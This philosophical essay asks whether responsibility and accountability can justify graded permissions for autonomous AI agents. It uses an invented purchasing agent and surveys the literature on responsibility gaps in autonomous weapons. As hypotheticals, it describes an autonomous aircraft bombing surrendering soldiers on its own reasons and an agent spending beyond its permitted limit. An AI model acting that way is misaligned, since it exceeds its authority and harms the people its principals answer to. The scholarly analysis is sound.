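# Whether responsibility can justify graded permissions for autonomous AI agents

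## What permission, autonomy and responsibility mean here

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, accounts or machines. It acts on behalf of a principal, a person or organisation that has to decide how much the agent may do before it stops to ask. One approach, familiar from human workplaces, is to tie this freedom to responsibility, so that people may do more on their own when they, or someone above them, can answer for what they do. It is an open question whether this approach carries over to software, which nobody can blame, question or punish quite as they would a person.

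An invented case makes the choice concrete. A company uses a purchasing agent to buy its supplies, from printer paper to machine parts, and can set it at any of five levels:

1. The agent suggests orders, and staff place them.
2. The agent places an order after a member of staff approves it.
3. The agent places orders of up to £500 alone.
4. The agent places orders of up to £50,000 alone and reports them afterwards.
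5. The agent chooses suppliers and signs contracts.

Permission means what an agent may do without asking first. Here, permission is graded into ordered levels, and the company can raise or lower an agent's level. The steps between levels are uneven. The sum grows a hundredfold from level 3 to level 4, while level 5 changes the kind of act, since a contract can tie the company to a supplier for years.

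### Capability, autonomy and permission

Capability is what the software is able to do, and permission is what it is allowed to do. Even if the software could negotiate good contracts from its first day, it would not follow that the company should start it at level 5. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, point out that firms treat employees the same way, and may require approval even for a task that someone is fully able to do. Permission also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a robot that is allowed to run by itself in a warehouse. If it were moved to a care home, its skills would be the same, but its permission to run by itself would not carry over.

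Access also differs from permission. The purchasing agent's login may allow an order for £100,000 even though its instructions set a limit of £500. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that neither ability nor valid access settles what an agent should be free to do, because the evidence that once justified its authority can become outdated. He gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. After a severe market disruption, those assumptions no longer hold, so the test results no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though its software hasn't changed.

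Autonomy has the least settled meaning of these terms. In moral philosophy it can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that computer scientists tend to use it to mean performing complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. By this definition, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action.

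Other scales blur this. One by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), rises from systems that can do a single automated task to those that can do a range of tasks, then most tasks. These are levels of ability, whatever they are called. Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role instead. They illustrate all five roles with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same, and a user who wants a research report on generative AI in the United States.

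| User's role | How the agent works on the report | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search queries and summarises documents on request | The plan and the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does some tasks while the user does others | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which literature to explore further | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
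| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or another obstacle it cannot clear, or an action that needs sign-off | Can approve or refuse, and supply passwords |
| 5. Observer | Produces the full report, finding its own way round obstacles | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The purchasing agent's levels do not match these roles exactly. At levels 1 and 2 the staff are close to operators, since no money moves until one of them acts or agrees. At levels 3 and 4 they are approvers, who hear from the agent beforehand only when an order exceeds the limit. Level 5 comes nearest to the observer, though a sensible company would keep more than an off-switch. The roles describe how a person takes part but not how much is at stake when that person is absent, so a hundredfold rise in spending leaves the user's role unchanged.

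The scale is also not meant to settle which level an agent should have. Feng and colleagues call their sketches descriptive. They propose "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would confirm that an agent works at a given level and no higher, but a certificate would only let others check the level, not justify choosing it. Autonomy is what the agent does without asking, and permission is what it may do without asking. An agent at level 3 that checks with staff over every £20 order uses less autonomy than its permission allows, and one that spends £5,000 without asking has exceeded its permission.

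### Three senses of responsibility

Calling someone responsible can mean at least three things. An act is *attributable* to an agent if it expresses the agent's own aims or character. An agent is *answerable* if others can properly ask for its reasons and it can give them. An agent is *accountable* if it must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability (*Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Shoemaker (2011) argued for distinguishing all three in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*.

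Smith (2012) discusses what it takes to be answerable in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She observes that nobody can justify her own height, so someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for a cause. Someone who asks about a thing that reflects a person's judgement can be asking for a justification. If a purchasing agent has just bought 400 unwanted chairs, someone who asks it "why?" could be asking for either.

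Psychopaths show that a person can be responsible in some senses but not others. On Shoemaker's account, which Talbert (2016) sets out in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him because it shows what he is like, and disdain for it is fitting. He is not answerable for it in the full sense, because he has serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons, so there is little point in asking why he did not act on them. Nor is he accountable in Shoemaker's moral sense. It is fitting to angrily demand that an accountable person grasp what he has done, but a psychopath's lack of empathy stops him from grasping it. A court can still question, convict and imprison him, so he is accountable in the institutional sense given above. That sense matters most for permissions, because a company or a court can apply it without first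 settling what goes on in anyone's mind.

Smith rejects the three-way division. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. Even if she is right, the company setting permissions must still ask separately whether anyone can give reasons for a purchase and whether anyone will bear the consequences if the reasons are bad.

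Answering for an outcome is also different from taking the blame for it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the principal of an AI agent must first answer for what happened, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. A purchasing manager who can show that she set a reasonable limit and checked the reports has answered for the chairs, even though the company still has them.

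### The parts of accountability

The institutional sense comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007), a public administration article on the European Union. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum need scrutinize it. Bovens also sides with those who include possible consequences in the definition, because he thinks that without them an actor is only providing information.

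He had officials and public bodies in mind, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that frameworks like his were developed for people and organisations. How much of his framework applies to the purchasing agent with the 400 chairs?

The agent can still partly explain its actions. It can supply a log of the prices it compared and a paragraph on why it chose as it did, though it is doubtful whether that paragraph reports what actually produced the order. Questioning the agent also looks feasible. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a fictional earthquake rescue in which a robot delivers supplies hours late and a human operator demands an explanation. The robot replies that it met an obstacle missing from its map. Asked why it did not request a new aerial survey, it cites a rule that allowed this only when the map was at least a day old,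 and its map was two hours old. The operator decides that the rule is bad and changes it for every robot. The example assumes that the robots kept the right records before anyone asked for them.

Judging is the forum's job and requires less of the software, but the forum needs something to judge. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability into request, response, debate, judgement, sanction and update, and notes that discussions of accountable AI often leave out the debate. Without it, the exchange ends when the system or its maker supplies the requested information, and a forum that cannot challenge a weak answer has a poor basis for its judgement.

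Consequences are the most doubtful part. Nobody in the rescue story loses a job or is penalised for the delay; the remedy is a better rule. Kun holds that accountability requires sanctions. Shajari observes that employers can trust staff with wide discretion partly because staff could lose their jobs or reputations through misconduct, and that software agents do not respond to such incentives or face penalties in the way people do. The purchasing agent has no wages to dock, and any fine would come out of the company's account. Bovens, however, defines consequences broadly enough to include a forum's power to block or amend an actor's decisions, and the company can certainly cancel the chair order and move the agent down to level 2. It is less clear that these are consequences *for the agent* rather than repairs made by its owner.

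People can easily miss that this last part is in doubt, because humanlike software encourages its users to treat it as an accountable person (*Follow the Norm*, 2026). An agent that apologises fluently for the chairs will seem more accountable than it is.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot bear the consequences, a person would have to, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines there may be no person who can. It starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which includes knowing the relevant facts. People have this control over ordinary machines because a manual, written or implicit, specifies what the machine will do. For example, if a house burns down while its owner is using a candle properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

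Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did. The people in the building did not control it either. A responsibility gap, in the sense Matthias introduced, is a harm for which someone seemingly should be responsible but no one justly can be. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that a storm that wrecks a house leaves no gap, even though no one can justly be held responsible, because nobody reasonably expects to find a culprit.

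Matthias was writing about neural networks in lifts and toy robots, but his premise about learning fits some current agents well, such as the systems Shajari describes, which rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory while they work. His argument is weaker when it moves from "nobody controlled this act" to "nobody is responsible". In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. By the same reasoning, someone can be responsible for granting a permission even if they aren't responsible for the particular act. The purchasing manager, for example, may have had full control over the decision to put the agent at level 4 but no control over the order for chairs.

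Philosophers also disagree about what would close a gap. Da Silva reports the view that some apparent gaps in accountability disappear once someone gives reasons, as answerability requires. He replies that an explanation does not obviously help someone who needs redress. For example, a supplier whose contract the agent wrongly cancelled wants compensation as well as a log explaining what happened.

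### Three ways to set permission

An accountability-based scheme sets permission by how well others can hold the agent or its principal to account. A capability-based scheme sets it by what the agent has shown it can do. A risk-based scheme sets it by the likelihood, size and reversibility of the harm the agent might cause.

Working proposals tend to mix them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are low-stakes and reversible, which is a test of risk. But it would derive that permission from things like membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. Zheng and colleagues also weigh capability and risk, but they cap "allowed autonomy levels" at the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

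Such mixtures make it hard to see how much each ingredient contributes to the justification. For responsibility, the dispute is whether answerability can justify a scale of permission or only a yes or no. The same manager answers for the purchasing agent whether its limit is £500 or £50,000, and raising the limit a hundredfold does not make her a hundred times more answerable. If answerability is a condition that a company either meets or fails, it might determine whether the agent may buy anything alone, but not where the company should set the limit. Robert Sparrow's well-known argument against autonomous weapons treats responsibility as a condition of this kind, which must be met for the machine to be used at all.

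There is also a case for treating responsibility as a scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* considers it likely that responsible agency is a matter of degree, with children as the clearest case. Parents give children more freedom in stages. Each part of Bovens's definition can also be stronger or weaker. For example, logs vary in thoroughness, and principals vary in how much money they have.

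Any such scale would also have to connect permission, which the company grants before the agent acts, with accountability, which as Bovens defines it comes afterwards. Among people, the two are connected because those who expect to face questions later tend to take more care now. The purchasing manager can feel that pressure, but if the agent cannot, any argument for giving it more freedom has to rely on her accountability.

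## The argument that no agent may act unless someone can answer for it

The idea that a machine may act only if someone can answer for it has its best-known defence in the ethics of war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft with an advanced AI in place of a pilot. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and its orders were not confused. The AI had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other troops, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

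1. Killing in war is permissible only if others can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills, nobody can justly hold its designers, its commander or the machine itself responsible.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

He uses "truly autonomous" in the philosophers' sense, which requires that the weapon's acts originate in the weapon and reflect its own ends, which it forms and revises from experience. He thought that the weapons of 2007 were not like this and raised no moral questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His conclusion also does not automatically cover every AI agent that works alone.

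### Why someone has to be responsible

Sparrow defends his condition on killing partly by appealing to respect. He says that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone being responsible. In his view, the least it owes its enemies is that someone accepts, or could fairly be made to accept, responsibility for the decision to kill them. He thinks relatives of the dead are also entitled to an explanation of why they died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

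He also argues that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, courts cannot prosecute them, and he expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight. The laws of war also depend on there being people they apply to. A rule requiring combatants to spare civilians, for example, presupposes that a person answers for an attack that breaks it.

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, especially in war, and that sometimes no one can justly be held responsible for them. A weapon fails the condition only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

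### Why no one seems to qualify

If the designers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. Sparrow's more important point, which Matthias also made about his lift, is that the makers of a system that learns can neither predict nor control its choices. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

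Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders shelling answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but less well for one that chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. The more the weapon decides for itself, the greater the risk of punishing the officer for something she did not control.

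The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish it, since he thinks punishment requires suffering. If a machine could suffer as people do, it would be a moral person, and the army would have as much reason to grieve for it as for a human soldier. There would then be little point in sending it to war in a human's place.

He compares this predicament to that of child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but understand too little of what they are doing to deserve punishment. He expects intelligent weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could still insist on blaming the commanding officer, which would be unfair to the officer, but blaming nobody would wrong the people killed.

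An army could also make a person approve every attack. The manager of a US Army robotics programme assured Sparrow that it would do this. Sparrow grants that approval would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for human decisions and enemies attack the communication links. He is also unsure that approval is enough. If a pilot fires because an AI display has marked another aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the decision was hers. Office work has a milder version of this problem. An employee who has read only an AI purchasing agent's own price comparison lacks the information to judge the order she approves.

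### People who deploy a half-competent agent

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept Sparrow's assumption that saving more lives overall is not enough to justify a killing, but they reject his argument. They start with child soldiers, where they think he has misjudged who is responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who took part are clearly responsible for the killings these children carried out, because they armed the children and led them into actions likely to result in unjust killings.

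Kony may seem too easy a case, since unjust killing was the purpose of his operations, so they add the case of a learner driver. An adult who gives a learner the keys and fails to go along is negligent and responsible for what follows, even if the learner can nearly drive.

They accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully morally responsible for it. But no adult had armed the boys or sent them out to do anything, whereas someone chose to deploy the autonomous weapon, just as someone chose to give the purchasing agent a company account.

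This is a convincing reply to the idea that a machine's independence removes the responsibility of whoever deployed it. However, it treats that person as responsible because they were negligent, and if deploying the weapon is negligent, the army shouldn't deploy it, which Sparrow could readily accept. The harder case is an agent so reliable that using it isn't negligent, but which still occasionally does something terrible. Unlike a learner driver, who becomes responsible for her own driving when she passes her test, an AI agent doesn't become responsible for its actions by passing one.

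Someone could also volunteer to fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a military conflict, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the robots do. That would weaken Sparrow's complaint that holding the officer responsible is unfair to her, at least if she was free to refuse, but it would give her no more control over the weapon.

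### Harm that is nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering to deal with the reliable agent that occasionally fails. A system's *tolerance level* is the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs to build, how valuable it is, and how much harm its failures would do and to whom. A bridge, for example, might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20°C to +50°C, and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, no one is at fault for the deaths, because making the bridge strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

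Some products can't be judged by a single failure. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, can cause hallucinations. Suppose it should do so in no more than one patient in 1,000. A regulator couldn't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug meets that standard, and would have to look at the rate across everyone who took it. The company that sells the drug knows it can cause serious harm, so Simpson and Müller hold the company responsible for that harm and think it may owe compensation. But they don't think the company is to *blame* if it has done everything morality required of it.

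They divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities must set the required reliability, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the weapon still attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, there may be nobody to blame for the civilian's death.

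Simpson and Müller think using autonomous weapons is acceptable only if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as the technology allows. The army's own soldiers would gain more, since they would face no risk, but the civilians would gain too. Similarly, a dam exposes the villagers below it to the new danger that it will burst, but they are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown. Simpson and Müller don't present these conditions as sufficient, but they conclude "Regulate; don't ban."

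The tolerance level does not quite cover Sparrow's own example, because his aircraft did not malfunction. Simpson and Müller say that blameless malfunctions belong to less autonomous systems, whose programmers have fixed their goals. For the aircraft, they would have to rely on their argument about child soldiers. But the tolerance level suits a purchasing agent well, since its goals come from the company and its mistakes look more like faults than crimes. The company's position is also closer to the drug maker's than to the bridge engineer's after a freak flood, because the company knows in advance that some orders will go wrong. It can therefore be free of blame and still owe something to the people it harms.

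The remaining argument appeals to respect, and a good safety record does not obviously answer it. Simpson and Müller reply that respect depends partly on convention. People no longer think artillery more disrespectful than face-to-face combat, and they may get used to robots as well. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, adds that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people its weapons killed. He also thinks that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. Sparrow developed his appeal to respect further in *Robots and respect* (2016), and a reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) called the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory.

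These replies work if respect depends on what an army's conduct expresses. But they don't give the relatives the answer that Sparrow argues they are owed. A widow can't learn from a monument who deployed the weapon or why. To answer her, the army needs someone who can explain and defend that decision, and this person need not have done anything wrong. So respect supports requiring someone to be answerable, which is weaker than requiring someone to deserve blame.

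### List's rule for high-stakes AI

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument beyond war and turns it into a rule for regulators. He starts with companies, which can do great harm through sloppy procedures even if none of their staff did anything seriously wrong. He gives the example of a ferry company whose failings left a shortfall in responsibility. He thinks part of the solution is to hold the company itself responsible. He expects the same shortfall with AI systems that make their own decisions, because their developers, owners and operators may all have been careful.

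Under List's rule, regulators would license an autonomous AI system for high-stakes uses only if the system was itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives took on full responsibility for it. To be fit, the system would have to be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the information it needs to make them, and control its own choices. Under the second option, its owners or operators might, for instance, be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if they were not at fault. The rule would not apply to a robot floor cleaner, and List leaves it to society to decide which uses count as high-stakes. He wants to stop people handing risky decisions to software and then escaping liability because "the algorithm did it".

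Da Silva objects to both conditions in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022). Da Silva argues that requiring AI to be *moral* asks too much, because such AI may be technically impossible to build and the requirement could keep useful systems off the market in the meantime. Doctors misdiagnose and injure patients even in the best health systems. If a diagnostic tool did better, regulators could check its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous, without settling whether it was a moral agent. This is a strong objection to requiring moral AI, but List does not insist on that requirement. He accepts that existing systems may not meet it, so for now his proposal depends almost entirely on the transfer of liability.

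Da Silva thinks the transfer is unfair. List worried that careful people are not fully responsible for what an autonomous system does, yet strict liability makes one of them fully responsible in law so that somebody is. The law already does this with contaminated food, but Da Silva points out that an AI-enabled military strike could do far more harm. It is also hard to say who should be chosen. Some members of a company have agreed to take legal responsibility for it, but nobody has an equivalent role for a medical tool that keeps learning after its sale, since its developers lose contact with it and the hospital cannot catch every change. The most plausible candidate is the company that made the tool, but then the rule is ordinary corporate liability.

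This objection seems to prove less than Da Silva intends, because having to pay is different from deserving blame. A company that knowingly sells a tool that will sometimes go wrong can buy insurance and raise its prices to cover the cost, so it has little to complain about. Da Silva considers a similar reply and answers that we must still find someone who could justifiably accept the role. This is easy with a purchasing agent, because the company that saves money by using the agent can also pay for its mistakes. It would be much harder with a missile, because money could not make up for the harm. If the answer is ordinary corporate liability, then List's rule is less novel than it looked, but not necessarily wrong.

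Da Silva suggests that medicine use no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without making anyone liable for harm that was not their fault. This would remove the need for a responsible person, but someone would still have to set up a fund and pay into it before any patient was harmed. Permission to use the tool would then depend on whether injured patients could be compensated.

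### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and they hold that there can only be a reason to do what is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

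They think people see responsibility gaps where there are none. Some harms are just accidents, and others are the fault of people who acted earlier, such as engineers or regulators, much as a saboteur can be to blame for a car crash the driver could not avoid. They also object to Sparrow's remark that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. If the machine has no moral understanding, a young child is a better comparison than an adult pilot, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child is not blamed.

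They argue that people should worry instead about a *control gap*. An agent has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control that it should have or, if it is a machine, imitate. A drunk driver has one because alcohol has dulled his ability to respond to good reasons, such as other people's safety. In practice, an agent with a control gap exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the real problem was whether the risk from such machines was acceptable. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close any control gap, for example through better safety engineering or human control.

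This change of focus is useful to anyone setting permissions, because they have to decide before any harm has happened. But Sparrow does not need the definition that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attack. He can say that killing is permissible only if others could justly hold someone responsible for it, and that with some weapons there is no such person. These two claims are consistent, just as a hospital can lack a qualified surgeon and be forbidden to operate without one.

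Closing control gaps would not prevent all harm, because even acceptable risks sometimes injure people. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks how these victims can make sense of what happened to them. They might accept that the risk was reasonable and still want an explanation, or money for the hospital bill.

### Whether a gap does any harm

Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures several bystanders. Excusing her because the vehicle acted by itself would be absurd. So responsibility gaps, if they exist, can arise only when everyone involved took proper care and nobody meant any harm.

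If that is right, there is much less reason to share Sparrow's fear that armies would behave worse if courts had no one to prosecute. A commander who carelessly or deliberately kills civilians with a weapon is as open to blame and punishment as before, and can still owe compensation. Only careful people would escape punishment, and they do not need to be deterred.

Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that it makes no sense to call something a responsibility gap, or a calamity, if it bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about words, since Königs himself says that if gaps are problematic by definition, then he is claiming that there are none.

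A better reply is that Königs makes carelessness sound easier to identify than it is. With a new technology, engineers may not yet agree on what proper care involves, and an injured bystander may have no way to prove that the maker cut corners. A maker that has taken proper care also has less reason to make the product any safer, unless it must pay for accidents regardless. List expects strict liability to encourage makers to build systems that are as safe as possible. Königs leaves room for strict liability, since he doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay. His argument is also chiefly about blame, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is several problems. A shortage of people who can explain what happened might be harmful even if a shortage of people to blame is not.

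Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option sacrifices something morally important. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it equally. The doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and if she asks a colleague to choose, the colleague will carry that burden instead. Letting a machine choose could spare them both. Danaher sees this less burdensome kind of delegation as a potential advantage of autonomous machines, but he thinks people gain it only if they accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

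But using a machine doesn't remove the human choice. Someone at the hospital decided to use it, and someone decided what it should prioritize, so the family of the patient who missed out can reasonably ask them for their reasons. Danaher's argument may still hold if it is only about guilt. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, he focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. A hospital could spare its doctors the guilt while still explaining its policy and paying for any mistakes. The argument also applies only to tragic choices. The decision to bomb the surrendering soldiers was not tragic in this sense, because one option was plainly right.

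### What the condition leaves open

If Sparrow's condition means that someone must deserve blame whenever an agent does serious harm, it is too strong, because it would also count against the malaria drug. A weaker condition is easier to defend: before an agent acts where it could seriously harm others, there should be someone who can explain why it was allowed to act, and a way for anyone it harms to get redress. Killing may require a stricter condition, but it is hard to see why buying office supplies would.

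The requirement that someone can answer for an agent does not determine how much the agent may do. When these philosophers need a threshold, they base it on other considerations. Simpson and Müller work out the required reliability from a system's costs, benefits and risks. List's rule applies only when the stakes exceed a level that society has to choose. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks identify control gaps by asking whether a risk is acceptable.

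Sparrow does allow for degrees, since he thinks it becomes less fair to hold the commander responsible as the weapon becomes more autonomous. But he gives no way to tell when it becomes too unfair. His scale also makes it harder to justify more freedom by pointing to responsibility, because on his account greater freedom reduces the commander's responsibility.

The weaker condition can at most set a ceiling on the agent's permissions, one that good performance cannot raise. The company with the purchasing agent would stop meeting the condition if a single bad contract could cost a supplier more than the company could repay. Below that ceiling, the condition gives the company no reason to prefer one limit to another.

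## Whether an AI agent can answer for its own acts

The company's purchasing manager can explain why she let its agent spend up to £50,000 on its own. If a supplier asks why the agent chose a rival's bid, she may not be able to say much, because she took no part in that choice. The agent can produce an answer in seconds, but it answers for its choice only if it can act for reasons that others can judge and the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the choice.

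### Pettit's three conditions

People who hold someone responsible assume that she shares certain judgements of value and can act on them, as Pettit argues in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*. The philosopher's fuller account, which Courtenage (2023) restates in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

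1. The agent faces a choice that could do good or harm.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options.
3. It has enough control to choose as it judges.

List's requirements for a fit AI system are nearly the same.

An order for printer paper rarely meets the first condition, because the choice of brand has little moral importance. But suppose two suppliers offer the same machine parts, and inspectors have reported forced labour at the cheaper one. The choice between them matters morally, whoever makes it. The agent will face more choices of this kind at level 5, where it selects suppliers, than at level 3, where it places small orders.

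The second condition requires evidence as well as understanding. If the purchasing software shows the agent only prices and delivery dates, the agent can't take the inspectors' report into account. The company can fix that by giving the agent the report. Understanding is harder to establish, because although today's language models can explain in detail why forced labour is wrong, philosophers disagree about whether a fluent explanation amounts to understanding.

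The third condition separates knowing what is right from being able to act on it. The agent might write that the cheaper supplier is unacceptable and then order from it anyway. Staff could test for this by holding the prices fixed, changing the inspectors' findings and seeing whether the orders change. An agent told always to take the lowest bid would fail, as would a clerk with the same instructions. Whether an agent meets Pettit's conditions therefore depends partly on how the company sets it up.

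### Whether moral agency needs consciousness

Some philosophers think software can't be a moral agent, however well it performs, because it isn't conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so it has no subjective experience. Semler argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agents need: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding those reasons.

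Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, and these often involve no feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich for that reason, without experiencing anything in particular. Moral concepts seem harder, since a being that has never been in pain seems to lack some understanding of pain. Semler agrees, but points out that people think about someone else's pain without feeling it. They know that the other person wants it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects behaviour. Semler thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations.

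To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice what matters morally, count it for or against an action, and be able to choose differently when the reasons differ. Moral understanding takes more, since an agent could follow a rulebook without seeing the point of the rules. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A purchasing agent that understood what is wrong with forced labour should also object to a supplier that confiscates its workers' passports, even if no rule mentions passports.

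Critics reply that moral understanding requires feeling what others feel, and like Shoemaker they cite psychopaths as evidence. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand that they are doing wrong but lack the motivation to act on that understanding, in which case they would still be moral agents, though bad ones.

Semler's case is strong if one accepts these definitions, but they already leave feeling out. Someone who thinks that being moved by cruelty is part of understanding it won't agree that the robot understands. Semler's argument is also about what someone could build, and Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. The argument therefore removes one reason for ruling agents out in advance, but the company still has to find out what its own agent can do.

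### Whether a language model can commit itself

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the language models inside today's agents cannot be responsible for anything. On this view, a responsible agent must be able to bear commitments, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to take its acts as its own. Together these two abilities make up the kind of free will that matters for responsibility, and Keshet thinks language models have neither.

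Keshet argues that a language model's output, like a thermometer's reading, means nothing to the system that produces it. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is *mistaken*, because the thought meant something to her. Language models calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then pick one, often with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Keshet denies that this variation is choice, and holds that models that write out their reasoning first are only producing more text in the same way.

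Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. A buyer who rolls dice to pick a supplier has avoided choosing one. But a description of how a model generates text may be too low-level to settle whether the model chooses. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that a description of a human brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't mention choices either. In his view, a system has free will in a useful sense if people can't understand and predict its behaviour without treating it as an agent that has beliefs and goals, faces real alternatives and controls what it does. He does not think free will is enough for responsibility.

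List takes seriously the objection that a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. He treats whether it has them as largely an empirical question. That seems better than inferring the answer from the architecture, especially as Keshet's account of training is incomplete. Keshet writes that models learn by predicting human text and generate their own only after training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs during training and the developer adjusts the model according to how those outputs score. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that it has learned to do more than imitate text.

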